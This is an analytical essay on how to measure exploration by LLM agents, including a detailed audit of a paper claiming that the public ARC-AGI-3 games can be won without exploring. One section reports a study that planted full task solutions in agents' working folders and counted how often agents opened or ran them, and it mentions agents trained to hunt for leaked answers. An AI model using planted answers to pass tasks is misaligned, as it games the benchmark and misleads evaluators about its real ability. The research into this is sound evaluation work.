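The expected gain of a probe is a fairer measure than the actual gain, because a lucky first press on the eight-button machine provides all 3 bits. But the expected gain still measures what a perfect reasoner would learn from the results, so a script that presses the four keys in turn collects all 4.58 bits without drawing any conclusion from them.

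### What the agent can report afterwards

One way to find out what the agent itself learned is to ask it. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, had agents complete tasks in 30 text games and then answer questions about them, such as where an object was or which key fitted a lock. The correct answers come from the games' code. If the agent's own play could not have revealed an answer, the correct response is "non-answerable". The quiz score is the share of correct responses.

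| Agent | Tasks completed | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B with an added memory system | 18.3% | 60.3% |

The agent that completed the fewest tasks has the highest quiz score. Liu and colleagues conclude that doing is different from knowing, but part of the explanation may be the credit for "non-answerable". If r is the share of questions that the agent's play made answerable, A its accuracy on those and N its accuracy on the rest, then

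quiz score = rA + (1 − r)N.

Suppose an agent explores enough to make half the questions answerable, then gets 80% of those and 40% of the others right. It scores 60%. An agent that never leaves the first room might make only 5% answerable. If it gets all of those right and correctly answers "non-answerable" to 95% of the rest, it scores about 95%. Under rA, the first agent would score 40% and the second 5%. In the paper's breakdown, models often earned marks by correctly answering "non-answerable" to questions about directions and connections between rooms.

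The same problem affects another of their findings. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the small games and far fewer in the large ones, while its quiz score hardly changed. More of a large game goes unexplored, which makes more questions non-answerable, so the score could stay steady even if the model knew less.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that the main bottleneck is too little exploration, because models did worst on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked. But the models answered these questions badly even when their own play had revealed the answer, so too little exploration can't fully explain the low scores. It would also help to give the quiz before the first action, to measure how much an agent can guess without exploring, such as that the apple is in the kitchen.

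For rules, *ExplorationBench* relies on the list that a system states after each round of probing. In AlienCode, its programming world, a task counts as covered if the system has correctly stated every rule the task needs. Systems solved only 73.4% of covered tasks.

The other 26.6% may not be failures of exploration, because systems also failed many AlienCode tasks when they had all the rules from the start. The reports and the main score can therefore rank systems differently. In their best runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash stated 28 of the 31 rules correctly and solved 79.0% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5 stated 27 and solved 89.0%.

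Rule reports can also overstate exploration, because a system may infer rules from the examples it gets at the start. In AlienCode, these examples show the altered interpreter's actual outputs, which are evidence about its rules. The evaluator should subtract the number of rules a system can state before it starts probing from its final count. Counting false rules as well would stop a system from gaining by listing every rule it can think of.

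### Whether the agent uses what it finds

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to see it. In the Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified benchmarks, the solution was in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks through simulated apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

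The researchers counted how often the agent saw the solution and how often it then opened, ran or called it. If this happens in c of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that it happens at least once in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For a single attempt this is just c/n. The table gives the single-attempt rates for three models, each with ten attempts per task.

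| Benchmark | Agent saw the solution | Agent interacted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

Any such figure should be reported with k, the number of attempts per task. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 37% of single attempts, but it did so at least once in ten attempts on 82.5% of the tasks.

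The evidence suggests that the agents overlooked the solution's relevance, rather than avoiding it because they were suspicious or considered it cheating. The researchers had another model read the reasoning that followed each sighting in the runs where gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 left the solution alone. It found no case in which the agent suspected a trap. In AppWorld, GLM-4.7 almost never mentioned the solution. Written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced a decision, but experiments with prompts also support this explanation. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b, at the moment it saw the file, to consider whether anything it had observed could help, its interaction rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%. When the prompt told it to find and run the file, the rate was 95%.

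The three models are far behind the best systems of late 2026, so these rates may be out of date. The count is also easy to inflate. Any command that contains the solution file's name counts as an interaction, even one that deletes the file. An agent that opens every file out of habit, or one trained to look for leaked answers, would also score well.

For a game, it would be better to plant a result that no honest player would hesitate to use. Suppose pressing a switch lights up the left door in one version of a level and the right door in another, and only the lit door leads to the exit. A tester can then calculate

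P(goes left | left door lit) − P(goes left | right door lit).

An agent that always goes left scores 0, and one that always follows the result scores 1. But an agent that heads for anything bright also scores 1, so the tester should include versions in which the light marks the wrong door and an earlier probe could have revealed that the light was misleading.

### Choosing probes and learning from them

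An agent that never runs the right test has a different weakness from one that ignores the result. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to choose tests action selection and the ability to use their results belief tracking. It measures both by the probability assigned to the true answer.

For action selection, they imagine pairing the agent's way of choosing actions with a perfect reasoner that updates its beliefs after every result. The measure is the expected rise in the probability of the truth:

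final probability − starting probability.

On the eight-button machine, the perfect reasoner initially assigns the winning button a probability of 1/8. Three good scans raise that probability to 1, a gain of 7/8. Scanning button 1 three times raises it to an average of only 1/4, a gain of 1/8. These figures don't depend on what the agent itself concludes from the scans.

The belief-tracking measure adds up every increase in the agent's own probabilities over a run and ignores the decreases. This is a strange choice, because an agent that keeps changing its mind can score very well. If its confidence in the truth goes from 0.2 to 0.8, back to 0.2 and up to 0.8 again, the increases add up to 1.2, although the net gain is 0.6. Comparing the net gain with a perfect reasoner's gain from the same results would avoid this problem.

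Their most useful experiment needs no probabilities. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B questioned a simulated patient and then answered a medical question. Training it with rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy from 41.25% to 61.00%. The researchers also tested the agent with every reply from the patient replaced by "Unknown". This lowered its accuracy by 10.75 points before training but by only 5.50 points after. The trained agent depended less on the patient's replies, and had apparently become better at guessing from the initial description of the case.

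They also kept the agent's questions and the replies fixed, and had either a stronger model or a hand-written rule update the beliefs. Asking informative questions then correlated more strongly with success than when the agent updated its own beliefs. The agent had asked some good questions but had not learned enough from the answers. A tester can run the same check on any log by testing whether a stronger model can work out the rules from it.

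### New measurements or repeats

When results are noisy, repeating a test can be a sensible probe. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulate a laboratory search for the best protein among 160,000 candidates. The agent can make 60 measurements, each with an error of about 7%, and then picks one candidate. The researchers know every candidate's true value, so they can divide the agent's shortfall into two parts:

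exploration loss = best value that exists − best value among the candidates measured

selection loss = best value among the candidates measured − value of the final pick.

They also report the share of measurements that repeat an earlier one. The table compares five models with a simple script that tries small changes to its best candidate and retests the current best a set number of times per round. The artificial landscape consists of generated values, while the protein data comes from real experiments. The best possible pick has a value of 8.76 in both.

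| Agent | Repeats, artificial landscape | Final pick | Repeats, protein data | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 91.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 63.3% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Simple script | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |

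On the artificial landscape, the final picks are so close that they show almost nothing about how differently the models searched, but the exploration and selection losses show more. The three models that repeated most had exploration losses of 0.94 to 1.04, compared with 0.67 for the script, because they never measured the better candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the script, but its selection loss was 0.38, compared with the script's 0.23, often because it picked a candidate that it had measured only once.

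The three models seem to have repeated measurements because they failed to generate new candidates to try. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats. Noise wasn't the main reason, since the models still repeated at least half of their measurements when every reading was exact.

The script did best with 23.8% repeats on one landscape and 0.9% on the other, so no single share of repeats is right. A program that repeats one measurement in four at random would come close to the first figure without any judgement. Selection loss is also easy to keep low, because an agent that measures the same candidate 60 times has none.

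Repeating an action in the same state of an ARC-AGI-3 game reveals nothing new, because the game responds the same way each time. The share of such repeats in a log is therefore a simple measure of waste, provided the evaluator excludes moves the agent needs to get back to a state with untried actions. But a low share doesn't show that the agent has learned the game's rules. The graph-search agent from the preview competition rarely wastes a test because it keeps a list of what it has tried, yet it learns no rules.

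### Weak stand-ins for uncertainty and exploration

Some measures are popular because they need little knowledge of the environment. *Clearing the Fog* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts how often agents in a simulated online shop press "Next", "Back" or "Home", and classifies these as exploratory actions. They make up at most about 1% of all actions for agents trained with four existing methods. That is low enough to suggest a real problem, but the count misses other ways of exploring, such as opening a product page to check a price. It would also give a score of 100% to an agent that only alternated between "Next" and "Back".

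Their "Exploration Score" is the best reward an agent gets in five runs, so it measures outcomes and is inflated by luck. On a task with only success or failure, an agent that wins 20% of its runs by chance has a 67% chance of at least one win in five. Chen and colleagues warn that a similar measure, Pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds), can change with the randomness of a model's output as well as with the variety of its solutions.

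Other stand-ins use the model's text, such as the length of its stated doubts. The theory is that an uncertain model writes more sentences beginning with "perhaps" or "I'm not sure". But length also depends on the model's style, its training and whether the prompt asks for brevity. A model that is confidently wrong about a rule expresses no doubt, though it's the one that most needs to run another test.

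Token entropy, the spread of probabilities over the next piece of text, has a similar flaw. If a model is equally likely to write "push the box" or "move the box", its choice of verb has 1 bit of entropy, even though the model may predict only one result for the box. Making a model's output more random doesn't make it more curious either. Engländer and colleagues varied the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 and saw almost no change in how often gpt-oss-120b used the solutions it found.

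Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, mostly reflects how familiar the format is. When Chen and colleagues added the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the text of a Sokoban board, the average perplexity fell from 163.9 to 19.6. The rules and the position were the same, so the drop did not reflect less uncertainty about the game.

When the possible rules are known, a better method is to ask the model for a probability for each one and score the answers with a logarithmic penalty, so that its best strategy is to report the probabilities it actually assigns. Anyone who still wants a text-based stand-in should first test it on a game like Twenty Questions, where the true uncertainty, log₂|C|, is known after every answer. If the length of the model's expressed doubts doesn't track that value, we have no reason to trust the stand-in in a game whose possible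 rules haven't been listed.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends mainly on what the evaluator knows about the environment and can change in it.

| What the evaluator has | Measures to use | Needed to catch agents that don't explore |
|---|---|---|
| A list of possible rules and how the game responds under each | expected information gain, planning gap | a test of what the agent concluded |
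| The game's code, but no list of possible rules | coverage, a quiz | a scripted sweep, and the same quiz before play |
| The true rules | rule reports, new tasks that need those rules | a rule report before the first probe |
| The ability to alter results | the change in the agent's next actions | versions in which an obvious cue misleads |
| True values behind noisy readings | exploration loss, selection loss, share of repeats | a simple script with the same budget |
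| Only the log | repeated tests, and how well a stronger model can infer the rules from it | the stronger model's guesses without the log |

Anyone can use the measures in the first four rows on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, because the games' code is available. Listing the plausible variants takes the most work, but it is done only once per game, and the same calculation can then be run on every agent's log. Only the ARC Prize Foundation can use these measures on the hidden games. An outside researcher who receives a log from a hidden game can use only the measure in the last row, and needs the complete screens to do so, because a list of key presses doesn't show what the agent could have learned.

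## A worked audit: can all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games be won without exploring?

In May 2026 Keong Han Liew, an independent researcher, published a list of supposedly simple ways to win every public ARC-AGI-3 game. Most consist of one action, taken once or repeated up to 200 times. Liew concludes that the public set can't distinguish intelligent exploration from "trivial heuristics". If so, the ARC Prize Foundation's claim that agents must explore is false for every game that outsiders can inspect.

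| Supposed way to win | Games |
|---|---|
| One click, without observing anything first | ft09, cn04, m0r0, lf52, bp35 |
| One other blind action | r11l, vc33, lp85, tn36, s5i5 |
| One click, after seeing what actions do | sb26, cd82, ar25, sk48, dc22 |
| At least 30 presses of one key | sp80 |
| Up to 50 varied actions | su15 |
| 50 to 200 repeats of one action | tu93, re86, tr87, ka59, ls20, sc25, g50t, wa30 |

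Even if all these wins are real, six of them involved exploring. In the third row, Liew's language model chose to click only after seeing the results of earlier actions, so its decision depended on what it had learned by probing. A language model that reasoned between its actions won su15. Of the remaining 19 games, two (ka59 and sc25) need repeated clicks on one particular cell out of 4,096, and Liew doesn't explain how a newcomer would find it.

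### An agent that explores first

The same paper introduces an agent called AERA, which runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. AERA starts by exploring. At each step the model writes down a hypothesis, its doubts, its next action and a reason for that action. It stops exploring when the description of its doubts is short enough or when it has used all its allotted exploratory actions. It then takes one to three actions that could prove the hypothesis wrong. Finally, it writes a plan and carries it out, returning to exploration if something unexpected happens.

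With a budget of one exploratory action, AERA won four of the 25 games and got a reported RHAE of 0.2116. A random agent and a version of AERA that doesn't explore both scored zero. Liew takes this as evidence that exploring before planning works.

If the table is right, AERA's score comes entirely from games that didn't require exploring. In each of eight runs with this budget, AERA won between one and four games, and it won six different games in all: ft09, r11l, vc33, lp85, tn36 and s5i5. All six are in the top two rows of the table, among the games that can supposedly be won with one blind action.

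AERA won ft09 in all eight runs. Where Liew gives the details, it won with its first action, before it had seen the result of any action. Liew describes this as "rapid convergence", but the agent hadn't converged on anything, since its own uncertainty measure was 0.951 at the time, close to the highest value in any of the five games logged.

### The random agent should have won

Liew ran the random agent once, with one seed and 200 actions per game, and it won nothing. This is very hard to square with ten games that fall to a single action. If the agent picks uniformly among seven actions, the chance that it never picks a particular one in 200 tries is

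(6/7)²⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

On average it would pick the winning action about 29 times in each game.

One possible explanation is that the winning action works only as the first move. The agent would then have a one-in-seven chance in each game, and would miss in all ten about 21% of the time. A single seed can't rule this out, but it would be strange for ten unrelated games to share this property.

The coordinates are a more likely explanation. In the toolkit, the software that runs the games, a click is ACTION6, which requires an x and a y according to ARC Prize's documentation. The sample random agent in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit* picks both at random. If Liew's random agent does the same, it made about 29 proper clicks per game. If clicking one cell in 20 wins, the agent would then have a 77% chance of winning each game, and less than one chance in 1,000 of losing all five games in the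 first row.

AERA replies with only an action name, from ACTION1 to ACTION7, which leaves no place for coordinates. So the difference between zero and four wins may have come from how the two agents sent their clicks. The code or a log of the calls could confirm or refute this inference.

### The agent that refused to play

The no-exploration agent scored zero because of how AERA's planner works, not because of the games. The planner requires a hypothesis, and an agent that never explores doesn't have one, so it took no actions. Liew acknowledges this and calls it an implementation choice, but the abstract still presents the zero as a baseline for AERA to beat.

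A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did act without exploring. The table shows how many of the five games in Liew's comparison each model won.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 0 (took no actions) | 1 |
| Adaptive exploration budget | 1 | 1 |
| One exploratory action | 2 | 0 |

The larger model scored 0.2645 without exploring, the same as the smaller one with an adaptive budget. It scored lower with one exploratory action. With five games and mostly single runs, none of these differences is strong evidence. Liew suggests that the larger model picks more sensible actions and is therefore less likely to win by accident. That could be true, but it would imply that the smaller model's wins were accidental.

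A usable control would give the planner a placeholder hypothesis so it can act. Replacing AERA's exploratory action with a random one in the same format would also help. If the score stays the same, the model's choice of exploratory action contributed nothing to it.

### One action can't finish six levels

Every public game has at least six levels, and the player has to meet the winning condition on each. One lucky click might finish the first level, but it is hard to see how anyone could win a whole game in one action. In vc33, one of the ten, the sixth level alone takes people about 50 actions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation.

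The games with repeated actions have a similar problem. Liew's eight recipes total 889 actions, or about 111 per game. According to the game metadata that Liew quotes, the human baselines for these games range from 350 to 1,843 actions. Liew concludes that the games seemed hard only because the agent's budget was too small, but that would mean that repeating one action is several times as efficient as playing the game properly.

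Liew's recipes would win all 25 games in roughly 1,000 actions in total, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent built on the coding tool Claude Code that completed all 183 levels in 7,518 actions and beat the human baseline on every game. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, an entry called Tycho scored 100% for $2,986. Either the developers of these agents all missed a shortcut that is more than seven times as fast, or Liew's recipes do not win whole games.

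Results from individual games support the same conclusion. Liew's recipe for wa30 is 200 presses of ACTION1, the up key. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent that could write and run code to model each game completed only four of wa30's nine levels. The recipe for bp35 is one click. Claude Opus 4.6 probably clicked at least once in that game, yet it scored 0.0% both with Duke University's harness and without one.

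On a charitable reading, Liew counted a game as won once the agent completed its first level. Some of the ten one-action wins could be real in that sense. They would then show that agents can pass some tutorial levels without exploring, which the Foundation accepts and allows for in its scoring. But this reading doesn't explain why the random agent failed, since it should have passed the same levels.

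### Errors and lost games

Liew also reports a software error. If an agent sends a click with x and y explicitly set to null, the game engine raises an exception. According to Liew, the toolkit catches the exception and returns a win. This happened in 18 of the 25 games, with version 0.9.8 of the toolkit running locally. Liew doesn't count these as legitimate wins and says that no AERA result depends on them.

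There are reasons to doubt that last statement. Liew names nine of the 18 games, including ft09, r11l, lp85 and all five in which one click supposedly wins after a probe. The paper's totals imply that the other nine include all or nearly all of the remaining one-action games. So in nearly every game on the list of quick wins, a failed click can register as a win. AERA won ft09 every time, but in all four runs that Liew examined, the software logged an error on the click immediately before the win. Liew first treated this as a bug and admits that how the agent wins ft09 is still unconfirmed.

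The description of the error is inconsistent. The main account specifies null coordinates, but a summary table describes a click at (0, 0), which is a valid click on the top left corner. In the example game in ARC Prize's documentation, the code replaces missing coordinates with zero, so leaving them out also produces a click on the corner. An explicit null instead reaches the calculation that converts screen positions, where Liew locates the exception.

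The toolkit may not return a win at all. According to ARC Prize's *EnvironmentWrapper*, the documentation for the part of the toolkit that carries out actions, a failed step returns None, Python's value for "nothing". The sample code counts a win only if there is a result and its state is WIN. A program that stops when it gets no result and records the game as solved would count every error as a win. Liew's code may do this, or the toolkit may behave differently from its documentation, in which case Liew's account is correct.

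The same mistake could explain the wins by repetition. A game can end in either WIN or GAME_OVER, and GAME_OVER covers running out of actions as well as losing. According to ARC Prize, the only valid action after a game over is a reset, and the online service returns an error for any other action. An agent that keeps pressing one key will usually run out of moves or lives. If the program counts GAME_OVER or the error that follows it as a win, every game the agent can lose will eventually look winnable by repetition.

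Liew's step counts only loosely fit this suspicion. Four of the eight are round numbers (50, 100, 100 and 200), which look more like limits than the number of presses needed to reach a goal. The count for ls20 is 129, which could be 43 moves for each of the three lives the player gets in the first level. But one number in three is divisible by three, so this could easily be a coincidence.

The documentation and the pattern of results suggest that the wins are false, but they don't prove it. The inference might be right for only some of the games.

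Nobody appears to have published a replication, and the Foundation doesn't seem to have replied. ARC Prize's changelog lists one toolkit release after Liew's version. That release, version 0.9.9 on 10 June 2026, only adds detail to the error logs for remote actions. The changelog has no entry about null coordinates, perhaps because nobody reported the problem or because there was nothing in the toolkit to fix.

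Recording an error as a success is a failure of outcome validity, whoever's code is at fault, and the paper is useful for drawing attention to it. A fault in the toolkit could let anyone who runs the public games locally inflate a score by accident, while a fault in Liew's own program would affect only Liew's results. Official scores are probably safe in either case, because the online service requires coordinates between 0 and 63, and Liew didn't confirm the error on the competition server. But a crash isn't evidence about task validity, because a game that registers a win after a malformed click may still require exploration from anyone who plays it properly.

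### The reported score is too high anyway

Even if all four of AERA's wins were real and complete, the score would be wrong. Four wins out of 25 can produce 0.2116 only if each winning game scores 1.3225, which is 1.15 squared. Liew used the version of the formula that caps the ratio before squaring it, and left out the rule that no game can score more than 1.

| Assumption about the four wins | Score per game | Average over 25 games |
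|---|---|---|
| As Liew reports them | 1.3225 | 0.2116 |
| Official rule, every level completed | 1 | 0.16 |
| Official rule, only the first of five levels | at most 1/15 | at most 0.011 |
| Official rule, only the first of six levels | at most 1/21 | at most 0.008 |

The five-level row follows the Foundation's worked example. The public games each have at least six levels, so if AERA completed only first levels, the last row applies and AERA's score would be less than 1%.

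Even Liew's formula averages over levels, so a game with one of six levels completed could score at most 0.22. A score of 1.3225 requires the maximum on every level. The program most likely treated each game as having a single level.

AERA's score in each run equals the number of wins multiplied by 1.3225 and divided by the number of games, so it contains no information about efficiency beyond the win count. The paper's theory concerns how RHAE rewards efficient exploration, but its experiments never produced a partly efficient win that could test that theory.

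### The competition entry

Liew also cites an ARC Prize competition entry that scored 0.30 as a larger-scale example of the same principle. The entry has no language model. It tries action sequences exhaustively, stores any that win and then replays them. If it finds no win on a level within 180 seconds, it falls back on hand-written planning rules. Liew argues that this counts as exploring before planning because the program gathers information before it commits to anything. But the program doesn't form hypotheses about the rules and test them, so its score isn't evidence for an agent designed to do both.

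Liew also describes the 0.30 inconsistently, in several places as the result on all 55 private games and elsewhere as a public leaderboard score, which comes from a subset of the evaluation games and may differ from the final result. Liew compares it with a community best of 12.58%, but that was the winning score in the 2025 preview, which had different hidden games and a different scoring rule.

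It is also unclear how the program searches hidden games "offline". According to ARC Prize's toolkit documentation, competition entries have to play through the API and can open each game only once. They can restart a level but not the whole game. Searching would therefore use up real actions, unless the program has its own copy of the game. Solutions stored from the public games wouldn't help with different ones.

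### Do the defences work?

Liew tries to resolve the apparent contradiction between the two halves of the paper. The paper argues that the public games can show that exploration makes some difference, because AERA scores above zero and the two baselines don't, but can't show how large the difference would be on games that require exploration. It calls the gap of 0.2116 a lower bound.

The gap isn't a lower bound until somebody fixes the baselines. One took no actions, and the other failed at games that it should have won by chance if the rest of the paper is correct. The larger model did worse with one exploratory action than with none, which also counts against treating the gap as a lower bound.

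Before Liew's paper appeared, the Foundation had already said that the public set is "strictly" a demonstration and doesn't count towards official scores. Liew agrees that only the private games are a genuine test. So even if every recipe worked, that wouldn't invalidate the official scores.

Calling the public set a demonstration protects the leaderboard, but I don't think it fully answers Liew's criticism of the games. The Foundation says its games had to withstand a million steps of random play on every level after the first. If one click really won five whole games, that check failed badly, and there is less reason to trust it for the private games.

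*OPINE-World* (2026) provides better evidence on that question. It tested an agent on the same 25 games with and without the component that directs its exploration. A third version also lacked the component, but one time in ten it replaced a planned sequence of actions with a move towards a random object.

| Version | RHAE | Levels completed | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 65.97 | 141 of 183 | 13 |
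| Without directed exploration | 52.96 | 115 of 183 | 8 |
| With random exploration instead | 39.49 | 106 of 183 | 7 |

If 19 of these games needed no exploration, we wouldn't expect the way an agent explores to matter this much. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the full agent completed all 25 first levels and the agent without directed exploration completed 24, but on the sixth level they completed 21 and 14. So directed exploration makes little difference on first levels, the ones Liew's shortcuts might really win, and more on later ones.

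The version without the component still learns from whatever it happens to see, so it isn't a no-exploration agent. Some of the third version's losses may come from interrupting good plans rather than from exploring badly. The results suggest that better exploration helps on the public games, but they don't show that any particular game can't be won without it.

### The rerun that would decide

Checking Liew's recipes would take very little computing, because they total about 1,000 actions and the game engine runs at 1,000 frames per second or more. The program's criterion for counting a win matters more.

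1. Fix the versions of the toolkit and the games. The ARC Prize Foundation released new versions of 15 public games on 14 April 2026, including six of the ten that supposedly fall to one action, and Liew doesn't say which versions the agents played.
2. Log every call: the action, its coordinates, the state that came back, the number of levels completed and any exception.
3. Count a win only when the state is WIN and the number of completed levels equals the number of levels in the game. Treat GAME_OVER as a loss, and an empty result as an error.
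4. Test this rule on recordings with known outcomes. The ARC Prize Foundation has published 342 human plays of the public games. On matching game versions, the program should record a win for every play that completed the game and for no others.
5. Replay each recipe with valid coordinates. For the ten one-action games, try all five keys, undo and every one of the 4,096 possible clicks. That is about 41,000 actions in total, or less than a minute plus the time for resets.

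If a recipe completes every level, Liew is right about that game, and the Foundation has a serious problem. If it completes only the first level, it has only passed a tutorial. If the log shows an exception or a game over where Liew recorded a win, the record is wrong. I expect mostly the second and third results, because the games have several levels and the random agent failed, but a few games may turn out differently.

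The rerun would show what the recipes achieve, but not whether AERA's exploration helps. To test that, Liew would have to run AERA with valid coordinates and compare it with two variants, one that takes a random first action and one whose planner can act without a hypothesis. All three would need the same number of actions and many seeds, and Liew should report the levels each completes rather than a single score. A model as small as Qwen2.5-0.5B might not get past the first level in any of these conditions, in which case testing exploration would require a stronger model.
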